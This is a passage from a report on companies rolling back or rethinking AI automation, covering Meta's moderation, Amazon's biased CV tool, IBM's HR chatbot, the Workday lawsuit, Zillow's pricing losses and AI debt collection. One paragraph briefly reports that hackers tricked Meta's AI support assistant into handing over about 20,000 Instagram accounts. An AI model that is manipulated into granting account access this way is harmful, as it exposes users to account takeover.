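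Facebook also had too few people to handle appeals. The digital rights group EFF points out that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter and Facebook very few. In the first quarter, users had appealed about 8,100 of Instagram's removals of alleged terrorist content. In the second, Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts, and users could not formally appeal. They could still tell the company they disagreed, and it reviewed many of these complaints and restored some posts. But by suspending most appeals, Facebook lost much of the evidence of how often its software was wrong. YouTube's error rate looks worse partly because it kept its appeals open.

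### X announces new moderators

X, formerly Twitter, made deep cuts to its trust and safety operations after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In December 2022, Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, said the company was relying more on automation and had dropped some manual reviews. In January 2024, X said it would hire 100 full-time moderators for a new office in Austin, Texas, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* (2024). They would focus on child sexual exploitation and also enforce other rules, such as those on hate speech.

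X announced its plan to hire moderators days before its chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, was due to testify to the US Senate about child safety online. It hoped to finish hiring by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Musk's X aims to hire 100 content moderators in Austin* (2024). The timing suggests that political pressure influenced the plan at least as much as any discovery about the limits of software. X had also scrapped some of its rules, including those on misinformation, so some of the moderators' old work no longer existed.

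### Meta scans for less

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automated systems to find rule violations and would focus them on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

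Meta handed little of this work to people, although the change sounds like a rollback. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report something, so much of the checking stopped. Meanwhile, Meta was giving other work to AI. It used large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was confident they broke no rules.

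Meta soon reported that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025), and then that it had cut them by more than 75% (*Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, 2025). A platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. In the invented example, a classifier that flagged half as many bad posts and half as many harmless ones would make half as many mistakes, but the share of removals that were correct would stay at 31%.

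In most areas, users saw violating content about as often in the first quarter as before. If Meta's measurements are right, the company had been removing a lot of harmless material for very little benefit.

Later that year Meta published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). These figures combine decisions by software and people. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. But users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. A quarterly average can also hide a short rise in errors. According to *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025.

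### People who lost their accounts

Precision measures decisions about pieces of content, so it is little help in judging how often Meta wrongly bans whole accounts. In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned theirs. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 contacted the BBC, many after Meta accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Some lost businesses or family photographs. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access for 12 days to private Facebook groups where he and other patients supported one another.

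Many users blamed AI for the bans and for rejecting their appeals. Meta did not comment on that claim. It had acknowledged a fault that affected Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. Meta often restored accounts after the BBC asked about them, which suggests that reviewing a case again could change the outcome. However, reporters tend to pick the cases that seem most unjust.

The BBC understood that a human moderator had reviewed at least one of these errors, the case of a former teacher from London, and agreed that he had broken the child exploitation policy. Instagram later apologised and said he had done nothing wrong, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his experience. Human review is a weak safeguard if reviewers have too little time or information, or tend to accept the software's decision. The BBC's account doesn't establish whether any of these problems caused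 the error in this case.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case about a permanent ban in 2026. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that the board received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many commenters said that Meta had banned them for no reason they could understand, and that no human seemed to have been involved even when they appealed. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the number of comments doesn't show how common wrongful bans are.

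In this case, the Board agreed with the ban and criticized Meta mainly for acting too slowly. The account had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face, and Meta dealt with them only after she complained to employees she knew. The Board wants platforms to prioritize human review in borderline appeals, and EU law already requires large platforms to involve qualified staff in deciding complaints.

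### The return to automation

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on the outside contractors who review content (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta says it compares each system's judgements with those of its most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions, and switches over only if the AI does consistently better (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). This resembles parallel running, but outsiders cannot check the results because Meta has published only a few highlights.

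By June, Meta's schedule looked faster. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, reports that AI was already doing 50% of content review tasks and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of 2026. The 90% target is for tasks, although the headline refers to staff. It applies only to certain content formats, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

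If AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 90% and the total stays the same, people handle four-fifths fewer tasks. The number of reviewers would probably fall by less, because the remaining cases are likely to be the slow and difficult ones.

Hutchinson also recalls that hackers had recently broken into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. The assistant handles account problems and doesn't moderate posts, but people also work hard to evade moderation software. Meta lists scams and illicit drug sales, where offenders constantly change tactics, among the work that suits AI better than people. AI may have an advantage in speed, since a company can update a model faster than it can retrain thousands of contractors. But an attacker who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it everywhere the platform uses that model.

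TikTok moved in the same direction in August 2025, when it told hundreds of trust and safety workers in Britain that their jobs were at risk as it expanded its use of AI. It was also moving some of the work to other European offices and to contractors, so AI would not replace everyone who left. TikTok said that automated systems already took down about 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. That percentage excludes posts that reviewers examine and keep, which make up most of their work in the invented example.

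### Are language models better than human moderators?

Meta's published tests suggest that AI can already outperform the company's reviewers at some tasks. One system found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose which tests to publicise and does not give the underlying error rates or the costs.

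*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025), a study from the advertising technology company Zefr, compared six AI models with professional reviewers at classifying videos for brand safety, which means deciding whether an advertiser would want to appear beside them. The study's accuracy score combines precision with the share of unsafe videos found, and a perfect score is 1. The human reviewers scored 0.98 and the best models scored 0.91. However, the human reviewers cost $974, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the models that scored 0.91, cost $28.

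People were more accurate than the models but cost about 35 times as much. The test may slightly overstate people's accuracy, since professional reviewers also supplied the answers counted as correct. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the accuracy gap has probably narrowed or closed for routine material.

The invented example shows how much a better model could change the need for reviewers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless posts instead of 1%, it would remove 995 of them rather than 9,950, and 82% of its removals would be correct before any human review. It would still miss 500 bad posts, and reviewing flagged posts would not find them. To catch those, a platform would need people to check posts that users report, as the journalist's case required, or samples of what the software let through.

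## Why have employers withdrawn AI tools from hiring and personnel work?

Amazon dropped an experimental tool for screening CVs, and the interview software company HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces. Both tools had raised concerns about fairness and had proved to be of little use. Neither withdrawal returned much work to people, because Amazon's recruiters had never stopped choosing candidates and HireVue kept scoring interviews by other means. IBM has kept automating its personnel work, despite the common claim that it fired 8,000 people and then rehired them.

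### Amazon's CV-screening tool

In 2014 Amazon began building software to find promising job candidates and score their CVs from one to five stars. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from five people who spoke anonymously to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs.

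Amazon trained its hiring models on ten years of CVs it had received, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to common programming skills and more weight to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' CVs.

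A model can penalise women's CVs even if its data doesn't record which applicants are women. Suppose a company has received 900 CVs from men and 100 from women, and has hired one in ten of each. The word "women's" appears on 30 of the CVs, and three of those 30 applicants were hired. A model that estimates the chance of being hired would give the word no weight. But a model that scores CVs by their resemblance to those of the 100 people hired could penalise the word, because only three of those 100 CVs contain it. If the company had hired women at a lower rate than men, both models could penalise the word.

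Dastin does not report which kind of model Amazon used. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes it was the second kind. She argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that such a tool is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but it could not be sure the models would not sort candidates unfairly in some other way. Few people would think to neutralise a harmless-looking word like "executed", yet it partly indicated whether the applicant was a man. Any of the other terms might do the same, alone or in combination.

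Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources described the results as almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It might have kept trying to fix the bias if the tool had found excellent engineers.

The sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had seen the recommendations. Nobody outside the company can tell how many women lost a chance at a job because of the tool. Amazon kept a much weaker version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

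### HireVue stops analysing faces

HireVue sells software for video interviews. By late 2019, more than 100 employers had used its automated assessments on over a million candidates, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The software analysed candidates' word choice, voices and facial movements.

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the group accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition and of judging applicants with a secret algorithm. HireVue claimed its tools measured qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "cognitive ability", but EPIC (2021) called them unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

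HireVue gave up facial analysis in March 2020, four months after the complaint, and announced this in January 2021, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's article *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company's own research had found that its language analysis had improved so much that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value".

HireVue also acknowledged the public outcry. Facial analysis barely improved the predictions, so the company had little to gain by defending it against critics. It is unclear whether the complaint prompted the research.

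HireVue dropped the video analysis, but its software still analysed what applicants said, so the company repaired its product rather than handing the scoring to recruiters. Other possible sources of unfairness remained. For example, software that analyses speech may misunderstand some accents more often than others.

### How many people did IBM replace?

Many articles, including People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency*, claim that IBM laid off about 8,000 people in 2023, most of them in human resources (HR), and then quietly hired as many again. The number probably comes from a forecast that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, made in May 2023. He said that AI and automation could replace 30% of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office employees over five years, or about 7,800 jobs, as Brody Ford (2023) calculated in *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*. IBM planned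 to slow or pause hiring for these roles and said part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left.

Krishna gave far smaller numbers when describing what AI had already done. In April 2023 he wrote that IBM had gone from 700 people doing one fairly manual kind of HR work to fewer than 50 (Prakash, 2023, *IBM’s CEO says its new A.I. tools will be able to do*). Two years later he told the Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced the work of "a couple hundred" HR employees, as quoted in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*.

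These figures don't match, perhaps because some of the 700 moved to other work. Both are less than a tenth of 8,000. Krishna also said that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. These were different jobs from the ones AI had taken over, so the hiring was not a rollback.

IBM's HR chatbot, AskHR, did fail at first, but this was years before the supposed mass firing. Nobody used it when IBM introduced it in 2017. The next year, IBM told more than 20,000 employees to use it instead of asking the HR department. Satisfaction with the department then fell from +19 to −35, according to *The CHRO of IBM reveals what went wrong* (Burleigh, 2024). Burleigh gives different scales for the two scores, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

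IBM asked managers what they wanted from the chatbot and made its answers shorter and more personal. By 2024 satisfaction was above 80. People still handled sensitive matters such as misconduct and poor performance.

IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* gives its AskHR chatbot a containment rate of 94% for common questions. Articles often say that AskHR answers 94% of all employees' questions, but the figure leaves out unusual ones and doesn't establish that the answers were right. The 75% fall in support tickets since 2016 is better evidence that the chatbot works, although IBM also simplified many of its HR processes. The company says AskHR helped cut the HR department's operating costs by 40% over four years. IBM sells the software behind the chatbot, so its account is also an advertisement.

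In February 2026 IBM's head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, announced that the company was tripling its entry-level hiring. The headline of *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs* (Fore, 2026) attributes this to "finding the limits of AI adoption", but LaMoreaux's reason was that a company that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of mid-level managers. Recruiting managers from competitors costs more, and they take longer to learn how the company works.

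IBM rewrote its entry-level jobs on the assumption that AI would keep doing much of the routine work. Junior developers would spend less time on routine code and more with customers, and new HR staff would step in when a chatbot fell short. In October 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said he expected to hire more graduates, but a week later the company announced thousands of job cuts elsewhere in the company. It expected its US headcount to stay roughly level.

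### Mobley v. Workday

A major legal test of AI in American hiring is a lawsuit against Workday, whose personnel software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday's platform rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes of his application. He argues that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim of age discrimination.

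In June 2026 Lin also let most of the other claims proceed, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). One alleges that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability. Like the verbs in Amazon's case, such gaps look neutral but could partly reveal something an employer may not lawfully hold against an applicant. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

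More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions that could cover millions of applicants. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its customers decide which features to switch on and how to configure them, and it says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age claim.

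If the court accepts this argument, applicants may have to bring separate claims against hundreds of employers. Otherwise, a single supplier could be held responsible for screening across much of the job market. According to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software. That figure can include applications that recruiters read and rejected themselves, so it doesn't show how many people AI turned away.

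The court has not yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated, and the company is defending them rather than withdrawing them. A lawyer quoted by Sellers warns that employers are liable for their suppliers' mistakes. Stanford research found that a hiring tool can pass an overall bias audit and still systematically screen out some groups.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A tool screens 500 white and 500 Black applicants and passes 250 of each, so an overall audit finds no difference. But the applicants wanted two different jobs:

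| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 of 400 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Warehouse work | 50 of 100 (50%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |
| Both jobs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

The audit would do little to reassure a Black engineer rejected by this tool. An employer can find the problem by checking each job separately, but many jobs attract too few applicants for a reliable comparison.

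### The return to in-person interviews

Some employers are bringing back face-to-face interviews because candidates use AI in remote ones. In a video interview, an applicant can read out answers a chatbot has just written, or use one to help solve a programming test. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company was reintroducing at least one in-person round to check that candidates knew the fundamentals.

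Moving interviews from video to the office isn't a rollback if people were already conducting them, and an employer can still use an AI interviewer in its office. Employers that have publicly tried AI interviewers and dropped them are hard to find, and the best available evidence favours keeping AI interviewers.

### The experiment with 70,000 applicants

That evidence comes from a randomised experiment in the Philippines, which Jabarian and Henkel (2025) describe in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the call-centre company Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs, of which 67,056 were eligible.

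The firm randomly assigned 40,103 of these applications to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose. The AI interviewer was a voice agent that spoke to applicants by phone, used the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. About a quarter of all applicants came to a recruitment site, and those with an AI interviewer took the call there. Everyone who completed the interview then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to offer a job.

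Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to a person (9.73% versus 8.70%). They were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Much of that advantage came from the extra offers, but among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. In a survey, only 13% of the firm's recruiters predicted higher retention with AI interviews, while 48% predicted lower.

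Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they gave those applicants higher scores than people they had interviewed themselves. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) think the AI gave recruiters better information by covering the required topics more consistently. Recruiters may have judged recordings more leniently than conversations they had just had. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse, and the evidence suggests they were not. The revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* also found no fall in the productivity of the people hired.

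Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose to be interviewed by the AI. That figure probably overstates how many would have asked for it, because the voice agent phoned anyone who had not decided in time, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a person. In the group assigned to the AI, 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems.

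AI interviews also seemed fairer, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. AI interviews saved recruiters less time than it might seem. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

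The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became its unpaid chief AI economist. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume jobs with structured interviews.

The voice agent in the Philippines experiment collected information for recruiters to judge, whereas Amazon's models made the judgments themselves, based on what they had learned from past CVs. The experiment therefore doesn't justify tools like Amazon's, and an employer could reasonably adopt the voice agent but refuse those tools.

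### Why the pressure comes from outside

An employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant usually doesn't find out, whereas a customer whose problem a chatbot hasn't solved often calls again, and the company has to pay for the second call. If software discards the 50 best CVs out of 1,000, the company may still hire someone competent from the other 950 and conclude that the system works. Poor screening can therefore continue for years without causing the kind of trouble that made Commonwealth Bank reconsider its job cuts.

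Rejected applicants can't easily see the problem either, since each knows only their own result. Comparing how different groups fared takes a regulator, a campaign group or a lawsuit. By then the question is whether the employer broke the law, and good average results may not be an adequate defence. American discrimination law can hold an employer liable for a test that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can justify using it.

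A hiring tool that adds little is hard to defend, as HireVue concluded about facial analysis. Personnel tools for existing staff are different because staff can complain about them. IBM's employees had to keep using AskHR, and within a year the company could see from their ratings that the tool was failing.

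## What went wrong with automated decisions in finance?

In 2021 the American property company Zillow closed its home-buying business, expecting to lose more than half a billion dollars on homes it had overpaid for. In debt collection, AI callers recovered less money than human callers, and handing borrowers over to human callers after six days made up much of the difference. Banks and insurers may also have restored human review of automated decisions, but public documents showing this are hard to find.

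### How Zillow priced a home

Zillow was known for its property listings and the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's current value. In April 2018, as growth in its advertising business slowed, it began making cash offers for homes in Phoenix and Las Vegas. The new business, Zillow Offers, repaired the homes and resold them. By 2019 its chief executive, Rich Barton, was aiming for Zillow to buy 5,000 homes a month.

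The fullest account of how Zillow set its prices is the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), from a lawsuit by shareholders who accused the company of misleading them. The complaint relies heavily on press reports and unnamed former employees, and no trial has tested its claims.

Pricing usually started with the Zestimate. Analysts adjusted that figure, and other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then made an initial offer equal to the price it expected to resell the home for. If the owner was interested, Zillow sent someone to inspect the property, then deducted the cost of repairs and made a final offer. An owner who accepted could complete the sale in as little as a week or wait up to 90 days.

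Zillow therefore had to predict prices several months ahead, with little room for error. It planned to earn money from fees and aimed to keep its average gain or loss on homes within 2%, or $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

People could correct the software's price when analysts reviewed it and when inspectors visited the home. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer for some homes. By June this policy covered about 900,000 homes, far more than its analysts could have reviewed.

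### How analysts lost control of the price

At first, Zillow offered too little for homes because prices were rising faster than its models predicted. As a result, it made about 5.5% on each home before interest in the first quarter of 2021, well above its 2% limit. But many owners turned down its offers. It bought only 1,856 homes that quarter and was falling behind its main rival, Opendoor.

That spring Zillow launched "Project Ketchup" and began raising its offers automatically. A former employee who worked on its forecasts told the shareholders' lawyers that the first general increase averaged about 4%, and that the total reached 7% or 8% by July. The system applied these increases after the analysts had finished their work.

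One former analyst said he could change other numbers in the pricing spreadsheet but not the system's add-on to his valuation. He recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. He said about 10% of offers included an add-on at first, and 90% did by September.

Analysts complained to the machine learning team, which insisted that the system was working properly. Zillow sometimes asked this analyst to find out why a home had not sold after 60 or 90 days. He always blamed the add-on and concluded that the home would have sold at his price. He had a stake in that conclusion, because Zillow assessed him partly on the accuracy of his valuations.

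Zillow weakened the second check as well. It limited the repairs it would pay for, and by the summer of 2021 about half of the homes it bought qualified for only minimal work, according to another former employee. Zillow therefore deducted less for repairs and made higher final offers, even if the home needed the work.

The former employee who worked on forecasts said Zillow had raised its offers without changing its algorithms, which would put the blame on managers. But the analyst believed the add-ons reflected the prices the machine learning team expected in two or three months, though he couldn't give a specific reason. If he was right, the add-ons were partly forecasts too, and both the managers and the models were at fault. In either case, the people who looked at individual homes could no longer stop an offer they thought was too high.

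### Why accurate offers can still lose money

A company that buys homes can lose money even if its offers are right on average. Owners know things about their homes that the company doesn't, and they can ask an estate agent for a second opinion. They tend to accept offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low, so the company ends up with the homes it overvalued, a problem economists call adverse selection.

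Suppose a company makes offers for 300 homes, each worth exactly $400,000. Its software offers $380,000 for 100 of them, $400,000 for another 100 and $420,000 for the rest, so the errors average zero. But if the owners know what their homes are worth, they all refuse the low offers and accept the high ones. If half of the owners with accurate offers also accept, the company buys 150 homes and pays $20,000 too much for 100 of them.

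The table shows what happens if the company then raises or lowers all its offers by $20,000.

| Change to every offer | Homes bought | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 lower | 50 | $0 | $0 |
| No change | 150 | $13,333 | $2 million |
| $20,000 higher | 250 | $24,000 | $6 million |

If the company raises its offers, it buys two-thirds more homes but triples its loss. Three-quarters of the extra loss comes from paying more for homes it would have bought anyway. If it lowers its offers, it avoids the loss but buys only a third as many homes, which is hard to accept if its strategy depends on growth.

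Real owners are less well informed than these, and some will accept a lower price for a quick and certain sale. The company can also charge a fee to cover its expected losses, but to set that fee it has to know how large those losses are. Zillow's public evidence of its accuracy came from homes it didn't buy, so it didn't measure losses on the homes it did buy. In February 2021 its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners refused Zillow's offer and sold in the usual way, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%.

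Those were the homes Zillow had not bought. In the example, the refused offers are $13,333 too low on average. If owners chose based on price and the offers they refused were about right, the offers they accepted were probably too high. Rapidly rising prices would have hidden this, because Zillow could still resell the homes at a profit.

### From rapid growth to closure

The higher offers got Zillow more homes. It bought 3,805 in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. But it sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, as Michigan Public (2021) reports.

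Part of the backlog came from another attempt to save money. One former employee said Zillow had cut its rates for renovation work by about 20%, and contractors began refusing jobs. Each home that stood empty awaiting repairs cost about $225 a day. On a $400,000 home, five extra weeks would wipe out a 2% profit.

House price growth then slowed, which made the overpayments much harder to recover. Ignoring other costs, a buyer who paid 7% too much can break even in about five months if prices rise by 1.5% a month, but needs about 14 months if they rise by 0.5% a month.

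On 17 October, news broke that Zillow would stop making new offers for the rest of the year, which the company blamed on a shortage of labour and supplies. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that many of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was also trying to sell about 7,000 homes to large investors for roughly $2.8 billion. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it was closing Zillow Offers.

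Zillow took a $304 million write-down in the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, mainly on homes it had not finished buying. Together these losses come to about $30,000 for each of the roughly 18,300 homes it bought in the second half of the year. The homes it was offering to investors were priced at about $400,000 on average, so it had overpaid by 7% to 8%.

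That is close to the size of the add-ons the former employee described, which suggests the add-ons contributed to the loss. But the slowing market and the unfinished repairs also reduced what Zillow could expect to get for the homes, so the add-ons may not explain the whole loss.

A quarter of Zillow's staff lost their jobs in the closure. That was about 1,600 people based on Michigan Public's figure of just over 6,400 employees, or 2,000 based on The Philadelphia Inquirer's figure of 8,000. Six months earlier, Barton had been planning to add 2,000 people during 2021, many of them for Zillow Offers.

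### The dispute over what Zillow told investors

Barton explained the closure by saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated", but he left out the add-ons. The shareholders alleged that in August 2021 Zillow had credited its growing purchases to better pricing models and strong demand, without mentioning that it was deliberately paying more.

By the time the case reached the appeals court, the existence of the add-ons was not really in dispute. The court's 2025 ruling, which appears in Zillow Group's *Appendix* (2026) to its Supreme Court petition, records Zillow's argument that it had not revealed them until 9 and 17 November, after announcing the closure. Zillow was trying to show that the earlier fall in its share price had another cause. How much the add-ons contributed to the losses and whether Zillow had misled anyone remained untested.

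The appeals court let the shareholders continue suing as a group. Zillow asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but the Court refused on 5 October 2026, according to its docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). Later that month, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle the case, Stempel (2026) reports for Reuters in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*.

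The settlement still needs court approval, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M*. If the court approves it, there will be no trial to decide between the two accounts. Even a trial would have focused on Zillow's statements to investors rather than on whether software can price homes well enough to buy them.

### AI callers and late payments

Zillow never ran a comparison with people doing the same job, so its story can't show how they would have done. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for debt collection, using phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. Borrowers were randomly assigned to AI or human callers, so differences in repayment should reflect the caller rather than the borrower.

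The researchers also used regression discontinuity, comparing borrowers just on either side of a cut-off. These borrowers should be very similar except in how the lender treats them. Both methods showed that AI was substantially worse than people at getting borrowers to pay.

Replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments. The researchers suggest that borrowers may feel less bound to keep promises they make to an AI.

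A 1% shortfall may be worth accepting, because on a late payment of $300 it is $3, and six days of human calls could easily cost more. The later missed payments could matter more, because they can recur for as long as the borrower has the loan. A lender would overlook them if it compared the cost of the calls with only the first month's repayments.

These results are weak evidence of how well the best current AI would perform. The paper appeared in March 2025 and followed borrowers for a year, so the calls behind its one-year results took place in early 2024 or before. Voice AI has improved greatly since then. The AI interviewer that did well with job applicants in the Philippines in 2025 was newer, but it also had an easier task, because applicants wanted jobs and so had good reason to cooperate.

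*Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025), a slightly newer study, tested such models in simulated negotiations over repayment terms, without real borrowers. The simulations were based on records from a Chinese online finance company, with the real amounts replaced by invented ones. The models tended to concede more than human negotiators did. The researchers responded by adding separate AI components to plan the negotiation and judge the proposed terms, rather than returning the work to people.

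That study compared the models with only five engineering students and two people with experience in finance, so it doesn't show how the models would compare with professional debt collectors. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Giving away too much is a different weakness from failing to win a binding promise, and a lender could limit the concessions by setting a fixed minimum repayment for the AI to accept.

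### Have banks and insurers restored human review?

It is hard to find clear cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a bank, insurer or lender handed automated decisions back to people and a company statement or regulator's order confirms it. The reversals at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna involved customer service, not decisions about loans or claims.

Regulators have been paying closer attention. In October 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expected it to take a tougher line. The FCA has also called for clear limits on AI agents to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

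This guidance applied to the whole industry and did not order a particular firm to put people back in charge of a decision. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people who say banking supervisors are stepping up their own efforts to contain AI risks. Closer scrutiny could lead to such orders, but a firm could also satisfy a supervisor by testing its model better or using it for fewer decisions.

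Some officials doubt that adding a human reviewer is the best remedy. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that keeping overall accountability for what an AI system does matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Zillow's experience partly supports this view. Its analysts were involved throughout and noticed that the offers were too high, but they had no power to change the add-ons, and their managers did not act on their warnings.

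The lack of public cases is weak evidence that rollbacks are rare in finance. Banks and their supervisors usually discuss problems in confidence. A lender that starts sending more loan applications to its staff has no general duty to announce it, and its customers may never notice.

Many firms may also have had little human work to restore. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions that a computer makes alone, including some credit decisions. A bank that kept staff on such cases from the start could have avoided a rollback.

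Other mistakes may go unnoticed even inside the firm. A lender that approves a bad loan eventually sees the missed payments, but it never finds out when its software rejects someone who would have repaid. To measure those errors, it would have to approve a random sample of the applicants its software rejects and see how many repay.

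## Why did Ford and others bring back experienced staff?

Ford added about 350 veteran engineers because its automated quality systems lacked the knowledge that experienced staff had gained from earlier faults. The evidence doesn't support the many headlines claiming that Ford had fired those engineers and given their jobs to AI. Ford has since expanded its AI inspection. Syndio, a much smaller company, reorganised around AI and then lost people it had wanted to keep.

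### What Ford's executives admitted

Ford's executives spoke to reporters on 24 June 2026, the day before J.D. Power published its annual ranking of new-car quality. *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, TTNews' reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes Charles Poon, Ford's vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering. He said Ford had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements" would produce a high-quality product.

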